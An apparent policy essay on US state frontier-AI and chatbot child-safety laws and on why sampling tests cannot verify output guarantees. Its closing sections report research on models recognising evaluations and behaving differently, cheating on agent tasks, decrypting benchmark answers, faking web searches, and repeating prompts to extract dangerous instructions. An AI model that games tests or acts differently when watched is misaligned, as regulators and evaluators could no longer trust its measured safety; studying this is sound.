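
The legislature passed SB 1047 in late August. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions without considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He didn't individually criticise the reasonable-care standard, the release ban or the shutdown duty.

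Newsom's stated objection to regulating by size can't explain why he vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their use, and reserves its main duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A small company with a dangerous specialised model is no more covered than it would have been under SB 1047. SB 53 does drop the earlier bill's duty of care, release ban, shutdown requirement and audits, and Newsom may have had other reasons for preferring it.

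After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to help design new rules. The group included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had vocally opposed SB 1047 (Fortune, 2024). Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* credits the governor's working group with influencing SB 53.

### How New York lost its ban on dangerous releases

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Three of its main duties for large developers were to adopt a safety protocol, to put safeguards in place against unreasonable risks of critical harm, and not to deploy a model if doing so would create such a risk (Willkie, *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements*, 2025). The act had no shutdown requirement. Its sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, compared powerful AI without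 safeguards to a car with no seatbelts or airbags (Gounardes, 2025).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment, which became law on 27 March 2026, repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found that the result closely tracks SB 53. An encyclopedia article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, confirms that the talks with Hochul removed the ban on deployment.

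New York kept the published safety plan and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended law mentions care only in its statement of purpose, in a non-binding prediction that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

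The change matters most when a developer knows about a danger. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model gives expert-level help with a pathogen in 3% of attempts, and the developer releases it anyway. Under the 2025 text, New York could have argued that 3% was an unreasonable risk. Under the new text, it has to show that the release violated a commitment in the developer's framework, or that the developer misled the public or left something out of a required document.

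### What the three laws require now

| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Main duties of large developers | Publish and follow a framework | Publish and follow a framework | Publish and follow a framework, with a yearly independent audit |
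| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office | Attorney general; the agency for filings and fees |

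The three laws are so similar that the Illinois text, as the state's Senate passed it, is a good guide to all of them. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, and must review it every year. The subjects include the developer's thresholds for recognising dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using its models inside the company.

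A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. Smaller companies that train models above the threshold have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Developers must report only serious incidents. Illinois and New York treat the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. SB 1047 would have required a report on any theft that demonstrably increased the risk of a disaster. However, developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In Illinois, a developer has 24 hours to tell an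 appropriate authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Illinois's rule on false statements is more lenient. A developer that publishes a wrong figure for how often its safeguards fail hasn't broken the law if it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring audits. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) calls this the first requirement of its kind. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and its pay may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the duties on frameworks and disclosure. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The audit is narrower than the one in SB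 1047, which would also have covered compliance with the duty of care and the release ban. A developer can therefore pass the Illinois audit even if the framework it follows is weak.

Developers had some influence on the details of the Illinois law. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others about who may audit, what an audit includes and how to protect company secrets. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Carahsoft, 2026).

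The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of a developer's annual revenue of $20 billion, while the EU can fine the same company 3% for breaching its duties on general-purpose models. The total could grow if each missed test counts as a separate violation, but the Illinois text doesn't specify how to count violations.

### When a company writes its own rules

Unusually, these laws let a state fine a company for breaking a rule that the company wrote. US regulators have long sued companies for violating their own privacy policies, but on the grounds that the companies deceived customers. Under the state AI laws, a developer that breaks its framework commits a violation even if no customer read the framework. Critics have already accused developers of breaking their published frameworks.

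As a result, the same conduct can be legal for one company and illegal for its competitor. For example, company A might promise not to release any model that could help a novice make a pathogen until two outside laboratories have confirmed that the safeguards work, while company B promises to "consider external testing where appropriate". If both then release such a model after only internal testing, company A has broken the law and company B probably hasn't, even though B's model may be more dangerous.

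The law as a whole imposes a process duty, but what a company owes depends on the wording of its own document. A developer that writes "our models will not help anyone build a biological weapon" has arguably given an outcome guarantee that the law does not require, and one bad answer could breach it. If it instead writes "we will take reasonable steps to prevent" such help, it has taken on the standard of care that SB 1047 would have imposed on all covered developers. The second wording is safer for the company, so developers will presumably prefer it.

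The state has little power over a framework with weak commitments. A developer must describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects, and the attorney general can object if one is missing, but the Illinois text sets no minimum for the thresholds or safeguards. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can tell a signatory of the Code of Practice that its criteria for acceptable risk aren't appropriate.

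A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, this would let a company loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the new threshold three weeks later. A regulator could reply that the company must comply with its published framework, which at the time of release was still the old one. That seems the better reading, since the duty to comply would otherwise achieve very little, but the text is ambiguous.

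Still, a binding promise is an improvement on the voluntary ones that came before it. The Assembly committee noted in 2024 that SB 1047's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. Under SB 53, if a company skips a test it publicly promised, the state can prove a violation with the framework and evidence that the test didn't happen. It doesn't have to prove that a reasonable developer would have run the test, or wait for a disaster. In this respect SB 53 is easier to enforce than SB 1047 would have been.

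### Why the stricter duties lost ground

The Chamber of Commerce called SB 1047's requirements infeasible and argued that responsibility should rest with the person who intends harm rather than with a developer who can't foresee or block every use. CalChamber (2024) also argued that the federal government should handle AI safety. Li warned that the bill would harm American innovation. But the industry was divided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom in a letter quoted by TechYes that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

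The objection about foresight is strong against the first version of SB 1047, which called for a conclusion about a model before it existed. It is much weaker against a duty of reasonable care, which only requires what a sensible developer could have known and done. Hochul's complaint about specificity applies better to the later bills. Nobody had defined how much risk of a mass-casualty attack is unreasonable, so a company deciding whether to release a model would have had to guess how a court might rule years later. Framework laws avoid that problem by letting each company supply the details, which also explains why large developers find them easier to accept.

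Sponsors answered that they were asking for very little, and the Assembly committee called it "the bare minimum" to require basic risk assessments and to prohibit the use of models only in extreme cases. The committee also quoted current and former AI company employees to argue that companies' financial incentives made a purely voluntary system unsafe. SB 53 addresses part of that concern by making companies' promises enforceable, but it doesn't address the case of a company whose incentives lead it to promise too little.

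California's milder law became the model for other states. Hochul's amendments brought New York into line with it, which Morrison Foerster notes may make it easier for large developers to comply across states. Illinois copied the California text and added to it.

Developers still owe some duty of care under other laws. Illinois's SB 315 adds to those laws rather than replacing them, so an injured person can still sue a developer for negligence, though not for a breach of SB 315 itself. But a negligence suit helps only after someone is hurt, whereas SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek a court order against an unreasonably risky release before it harmed anyone.

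Colorado also replaced a general standard of care with specific steps, though for a different risk. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, required developers and users of AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company that followed listed steps, such as assessing the system's impact, was presumed to have taken reasonable care. Legislators first postponed the law to June 2026 and then replaced it that year with narrower duties, mainly to tell people when an automated system plays a part in a decision and to explain unfavourable results. They dropped the general standard even though discrimination in hiring is far more common, and easier to measure, than an AI-assisted catastrophe.

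### Can Washington override the state laws?

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for proposed federal legislation to override them. Overriding a state statute takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so an executive order can't do it alone. In early December 2026, SB 53 remained in force, and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

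Newsom wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress didn't act. The newer laws include provisions in case Congress does act. New York's new office can approve federal rules as an alternative standard for reporting incidents, according to Davis Polk. Illinois would let a developer comply with its whole act by meeting a designated federal standard, but only if that standard is substantially equivalent and includes independent audits. A developer that chose this route but failed to meet the federal standard would also violate Illinois law.

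## Can a law forbid a chatbot from being capable of harming a child?

In September 2025, California's legislature passed AB 1064, a bill on companion chatbots, which simulate a lasting human relationship. It would have barred companies from offering one to children if the chatbot was foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging suicide. Probably no general-purpose chatbot with companion features could have met that standard. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill because he feared it would shut minors out of AI altogether. A year later he signed SB 1119, which lists more kinds of harmful reply but requires only "reasonable measures" to prevent most of them.

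### What AB 1064 prohibited

The final text appears in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025). An operator "shall not make a companion chatbot available to a child" unless the chatbot is "not foreseeably capable" of any of these:

- encouraging the child to engage in self-harm, suicidal thinking, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
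- offering mental health therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions with the child
- putting the user's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
- optimising engagement in a way that overrides the safeguards against the other five

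The bill defined a child as anyone under 18. The attorney general could seek $25,000 for each violation, and a child who suffered actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, could sue for actual and punitive damages. The bill didn't specify how to count violations. If each child with access to the chatbot counted as one violation, an operator with 10,000 child users would have risked $250 million.

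### How a capability differs from an output

Suppose a chatbot encourages a child to skip meals in one conversation out of every 100,000. Under an ordinary outcome guarantee, the operator breaks the law when the chatbot gives that reply. Under AB 1064, the operator would have broken the law by offering the chatbot to children, even to a child who only asked about fractions. The attorney general could have proved the capability with a transcript from the state's own tests, before the chatbot hurt anyone. The operator would have found it much harder to prove that the chatbot was incapable of this, because no number of successful tests rules out a bad reply in the next conversation.

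The word "foreseeably" makes the ban only slightly less strict. It would have excused an operator whose chatbot failed in a way that nobody could have predicted, such as through a new trick for getting past its safeguards. But the operator in the example can predict that if children have a million conversations with the chatbot each week, it will encourage about ten of them to skip meals. Even with the best safeguards in the industry, the operator could still foresee those ten cases. Taking care was no defence to a foreseeable failure, so AB 1064 didn't impose a best-efforts duty.

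A more lenient court might have counted only reasonably likely failures as foreseeable. But the bill set no minimum failure rate, and its findings would have weakened the operator's defense. In them, the legislature declared that safety measures work less well in long conversations and when users express distress indirectly. A company offering unlimited conversations would have struggled to argue that it could not foresee such failures.

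### Could a general-purpose model have complied?

AB 1064 covered more than apps sold as artificial friends. It defined a companion chatbot as one that remembered earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asked unprompted questions about emotions, and kept up a dialogue about personal matters. Tosney (2025), in the legislative analysis *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*, explains that this included general-purpose chatbots that simulate companion relationships. One example was the version of ChatGPT used by Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking their help.

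A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) argued that it wasn't clear how a general-purpose model could comply without excluding everyone under 18. It gave the example of a chatbot that offers ordinary weight-loss tips to a teenager who hasn't mentioned having an eating disorder. That example is debatable, because such tips don't obviously "encourage" disordered eating. The coalition's better example is a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real. A kind answer puts the child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy, which the fifth item prohibited.

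The coalition's further warning, that students would lose customised tutors, was overstated. The bill covered only chatbots that did all three things, so an operator could have switched off memory between sessions for minors and kept offering them the rest. Keeping the memory and training the model not to ask about feelings would have been riskier, because a tutor that asked "Are you nervous about the exam?" might have counted as a companion chatbot, and an operator can't guarantee that a model will never ask such a question.

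### How legislators narrowed the bill, and why Newsom vetoed it

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's original bill covered much more. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), it would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots, social scoring and some facial recognition for children, and required developers to classify their systems by potential harm to children. The May 2025 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), still restricted emotion detection and training on children's personal information. It also covered chatbots that could foreseeably cause a "harmful ongoing emotional attachment", which would have been very hard to test for. In July, Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop the training restrictions, and the Senate's later amendments left only companion chatbots and the six listed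 behaviours. These amendments reduced the number of products and harms covered but kept the test of foreseeable capability.

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sponsored the bill. It argued that the harms resulted from companies' deliberate choices to simulate intimacy and maximise engagement. According to its figures, nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions by May 2025. In its tests, chatbots "easily" produced harmful sexual content and dangerous advice. These findings are good evidence that children needed more protection, and they suggest that the chatbots it tested would not have met AB 1064's standard.

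The bill passed its final votes by 31 to 6 in the Senate and 60 to 8 in the Assembly, but Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. He called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He wanted adolescents to learn how to use AI safely. Lima-Strong (2025) points out in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that his reasons echoed the industry's advertisements and letters. Newsom's reasons depended on a prediction that companies would exclude minors, and he didn't discuss whether companies might switch off memory instead.

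### What SB 243 required instead

On the same day, Newsom signed Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, whose text is in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025). Its main requirement is a process duty. Operators may let a companion chatbot talk to users only if they maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and they must publish its details. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

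SB 243 required the operator to tell users it knew to be minors that they were talking to AI, and to remind them at least every three hours to take a break. These were outcome guarantees, but ordinary software can meet them by displaying notices on a timer. On sexual content, the law required only "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from producing explicit images or directly telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. Newsom's veto message described this as a requirement to "prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material", which sounds like a guarantee.

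Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is greater. Even so, CCIA came to support the bill as an alternative to AB 1064, according to Lima-Strong, while Common Sense Media withdrew its support because it thought negotiators had weakened the bill.

### SB 1119, or "Adam's Law"

In early 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. They halted it after child-safety and civil society groups criticised its contents and the decision to bypass the legislature (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Companion chatbots*, 2026). Padilla's SB 1119, which Bauer-Kahan coauthored, built on the measure's framework. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records that the Assembly passed it on 31 August. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the same day by 39 votes to none, and Newsom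 signed it on 10 September. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

The wording of the bill's central duty seems to have changed late. The committee summarised the June version as requiring "measures that prevent" the listed replies. One bad reply might have been enough to prove a breach of that version, because a measure that fails to stop a reply arguably doesn't prevent it. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires "reasonable measures to prevent" the listed replies.

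| Duty | Kind | What would prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks to children before launching or substantially changing a chatbot | Process duty | A missing or incomplete assessment |
| Take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks found | Best-efforts duty | A reasonable measure not taken |
| Publish a child safety policy | Process duty | No policy, or an inaccurate one |
| Have a protocol for suicide and self-harm | Process duty, with a best-efforts element | No protocol, or one that lacks a required step |
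| By default, limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, with push notifications and long-term memory off (with an exception on memory from age 16) | Outcome guarantee, on settings | The wrong setting |
| Tell children periodically that they are talking to AI | Outcome guarantee, on a notice | A missing notice |
| Take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of reply | Best-efforts duty | A reasonable measure not taken |
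| Don't sell children's data or target advertising at them with it | Outcome guarantee, on the operator's own conduct | One sale or one such advertisement |
| Get an independent audit every two years, the first generally by 2029 | Process duty | A missing audit |

The guarantees cover things the operator controls directly, such as a timer or a sale of data. The operator only has to take reasonable measures to control what the chatbot writes.

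The 14 kinds of reply include most of the behaviours in AB 1064, as well as claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest and encouraging a child to hide their use of the chatbot. The legislature replaced AB 1064's rule against putting validation ahead of accuracy with a rule on flattery "disproportionate to the context", so an operator no longer has to worry about a chatbot affirming a child's belief in Santa. But the law doesn't distinguish between good and bad medical advice. If a 15-year-old asks how much paracetamol to take for a headache, giving the correct dose is arguably as much an attempt to "treat" the child as giving double that dose, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device.

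The penalties depend on fault too. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A violation that is neither carries no penalty, but the attorney general can still ask a court to order changes. Under most of the product rules, a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue for damages. Legislators dropped the June version's punitive damages.

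Suppose a chatbot tells a 14-year-old that skipping dinner every day is a good way to lose weight. Under AB 1064, the reply would have proved that the chatbot was capable of harming a child, leaving only the question of whether the operator could have foreseen this. SB 243 doesn't mention disordered eating, so the operator hasn't violated it. Under SB 1119, a prosecutor would have to identify a reasonable measure that the operator failed to take, such as testing the chatbot on questions about dieting, and show negligence to obtain a penalty.

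Under the text, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline. Once the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. Lecher reports that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, which leaves out the helpline option.

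The timing also seems to leave a gap. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors but doesn't say when, so the change presumably takes effect on 1 January 2027, as most California laws signed in 2026 do. The replacement duties don't start until 1 July. Unless another law covers those six months, operators won't have to give minors the reminder every three hours or take reasonable measures against sexual images.

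### Do these duties regulate speech or a product?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that limit speech, particularly laws that target its content. A rule about a product's design, such as a requirement that cars have brakes, doesn't normally raise a First Amendment problem. A chatbot is a product that outputs sentences, so companies and states disagree about whether a law on chatbots limits speech or regulates design.

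Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered the question in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that she refused to dismiss the claims on free-speech grounds. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, criticises her analysis as cursory. The ruling is a weak guide to the new statutes because it was an early decision in a suit for damages.

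The closest rulings on statutes concern social media, and they conflict. In December 2025, a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against design features that platforms know can be harmful, because it probably prohibited too much protected speech (Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025)). That is a bad sign for laws like AB 1064, which also targeted what a product might do to its users. In February 2026, another court blocked Virginia's daily time limits for minors (DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026)), so SB 1119's two-hour limit could be vulnerable even though it looks like a simple design rule. But in August a California judge refused to block that state's law on addictive feeds, regarding a personalised feed as a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not as speech (Stanciuc's *Judge won't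 block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026)). That reasoning would be harder to apply to a chatbot, which composes new sentences.

Minnesota has gone further than California by banning "nudification" technology. xAI, the company behind Grok, sued, and Masnick (2026), in *strict scrutiny*, calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". A federal judge refused to block it in September 2026, finding that the balance of interests weighed "heavily in favor of the state" (Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). However, the judge held it against xAI that the company had waited almost three months to sue, which Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticises, so the decision doesn't settle whether a state may ban a capability.

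Requiring only reasonable care may not avoid the problem either. South Carolina requires online services to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harms to minors such as compulsive use and severe emotional distress. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade group, argues in its complaint against that law that the duty still restricts speech based on its content. A court could say the same of SB 1119's rules on flattery and romance, which apply to particular things a chatbot might write. The default settings for memory and notifications look more like product design, and because SB 1119 is severable, they would survive if a court struck down the list of replies.

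## Can anyone verify a promise about every output?

Nobody can verify a promise about every output by testing a sample. If a law forbids chatbots from giving false medical advice, one screenshot of a wrong paracetamol dose proves a breach, but a million correct answers don't prove compliance, because the next one could be wrong. A state can enforce the law after a failure, but it can't use tests to certify beforehand that a model will never give false advice. The main exceptions are properties that ordinary software can check on each output before the user sees it, such as whether a picture carries a mark.

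### What a clean test proves

Suppose a regulator examines 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no false medical advice. If the chatbot fails in a share p of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the probability of n clean results is (1 − p)^n. The regulator can safely rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, which would produce 10,000 clean results with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, but can't rule out a rate of 0.01%, which would produce them with a probability of 37%.

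By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have produced the result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate not ruled out, p, satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had.

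For a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day, the rule gives these limits:

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

To support a claim of at most one failure a day, the regulator would have to examine the equivalent of three days of traffic and find no failures.

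Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single test unit would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 units running together would take 114 years. But the researchers conceded that testing could work for a system that rarely receives inputs and can be tested much faster than it runs in use.

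A chatbot is easier to test than a flight computer, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. At one cent per answer, 300 million answers would cost $3 million, which a large developer can afford. Marking them is much harder. A doctor who took a minute over each answer would need about 2,500 working years. Another AI model could do most of the marking, but if it had learned the same wrong drug dose as the chatbot, it would mark that dose as correct every time. Test results also hold only for the version tested, so a company that fixes a fault has, strictly speaking, a new model that hasn't passed any tests.

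### What a pass mark proves

A pass mark is a more modest requirement, but luck still affects the result. On a test like China's, with 1,000 questions and a 90% pass mark, luck typically moves the score by about ten answers either way. A model with a true pass rate of 89% will reach 900 on a fresh random set of questions about 17% of the time. If the company tests the model itself and can retry with new questions, the model has about a 60% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A model with a true pass rate of 91% will fail a single test about 12% of the time.

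A score of exactly 900 supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that the true rate is above about 88%. To be equally confident that the true rate is at least 90%, a regulator would have to require a score of about 916 and count every attempt. A longer test narrows the margin, but the result still applies only to questions like those in the test.

### Why real use is harder than a random sample

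The rule of three only works if the test questions come from the same mix as the questions people will ask. A tester can come close to meeting this condition for a program that reads X-rays. Wang and colleagues explain that tests of task-specific systems have an obvious target, a limited range of inputs, and results that other evaluators can reproduce. They argue that general-purpose models lack all of these advantages. Developers often test these models' general abilities with multiple-choice questions that look little like the tasks people give them.

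Some users will also look for failures deliberately. After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 0.03%, and at that rate someone who makes 10,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that a prompt which a model nearly always refuses can still have a small chance of producing useful instructions for making a dangerous substance, so repeating the prompt can be enough. A competent attacker will do better by using each refusal as a hint about how to change the prompt.

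A system can also fail in settings that the tester never tried. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. After a poor start, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A test in Anthropic's offices would have been a poor predictor of how the system performed at the Journal, even though the task was identical.

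Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, concludes that regulators should judge what systems do after release and treat tests as a baseline. Stoica reasonably asks how a tester could predict what a system will do with a tool that did not yet exist, but he has co-founded several AI companies and may prefer lighter rules before launch. The proposal suits harms that are individually small and easy to notice. It is much less attractive for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because even the first failure might be disastrous.

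The product also changes after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed when OpenAI replaced that model with the next. OpenAI was updating the model's standing instructions, which may explain part of this variation. Other companies can also retrain a model for their own purposes, and Wang and colleagues note that the original developer may not know how or why.

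### When the product can recognise the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars showed how badly an outcome test can fail even when the property is easy to measure. US law limits the nitrogen oxides in a diesel car's exhaust, and testers measured them in a laboratory while the car ran on rollers. The US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015 explains that Volkswagen's software monitored the car's speed, engine running time, air pressure and steering wheel, which nobody turns during a test on rollers. When the readings matched the official test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road, it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

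Volkswagen put this software in about 11 million cars worldwide. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The Jetta they tested emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. The European Union has since added a road test to its approval process.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating code on purpose, so investigators could look for it. A language model can develop similar behavior through training, without anyone intending it and with no line of code for an inspector to find. This requires telling tests from real use, which GPT-5.2 can usually do. When Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of the model to classify, it labeled 98.9% to 100% of those from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often mundane, such as exam-style questions or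 a request to produce a file called solution.py.

Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within months Chinese models went from almost no sign of recognising tests to nearly the level of American models. That is awkward for China, whose rules rely on a question bank. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a model that went further by working out which benchmark it was taking and decrypting the answers.

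Recognising a test does no harm to the result if the model behaves the same way regardless. The evidence on this is mixed:

- *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, discusses an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more, which suggests that its good behaviour had partly depended on recognising the test.
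- Anthropic found that the later Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour.
- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one sentence to a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and its author calls it tentative.
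- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for made a large one, and a correct description had the opposite effect to an incorrect one.

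The last two results may be compatible, since peralice's sentence also told the model what the benchmark measured. A regulator can't correct a test score by subtracting a fixed amount for test recognition, because the error can be in either direction. Measuring recognition doesn't solve this. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated judge found that the model's awareness of being tested had affected a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that this figure doesn't show how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. Recognition may not even be a single trait. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 open models and found at least three traits that were only weakly related.

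### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Developers can test a model under realistic conditions before releasing it. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply, and had the unreleased model write a new one. Because the conversations were real, they contained few signs of a test. The researchers then counted the misbehaviour in the new replies and compared their forecasts with what happened after release.

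The forecasts were off by an average factor of about 1.75, which is good for events that may occur a few times in 100,000 conversations. The worst forecast, off by a factor of 21, was that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The true figure was 35.2. Overall, the method was no more accurate than simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it usually did better where the rate had changed substantially.

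An inspector would struggle to repeat this work. OpenAI acknowledges that the best evidence on model behaviour often depends on private conversations that only the developer holds. Using an old public collection of chats instead raised the average error to a factor of 2.44. Simulations are also likely to miss very rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it.

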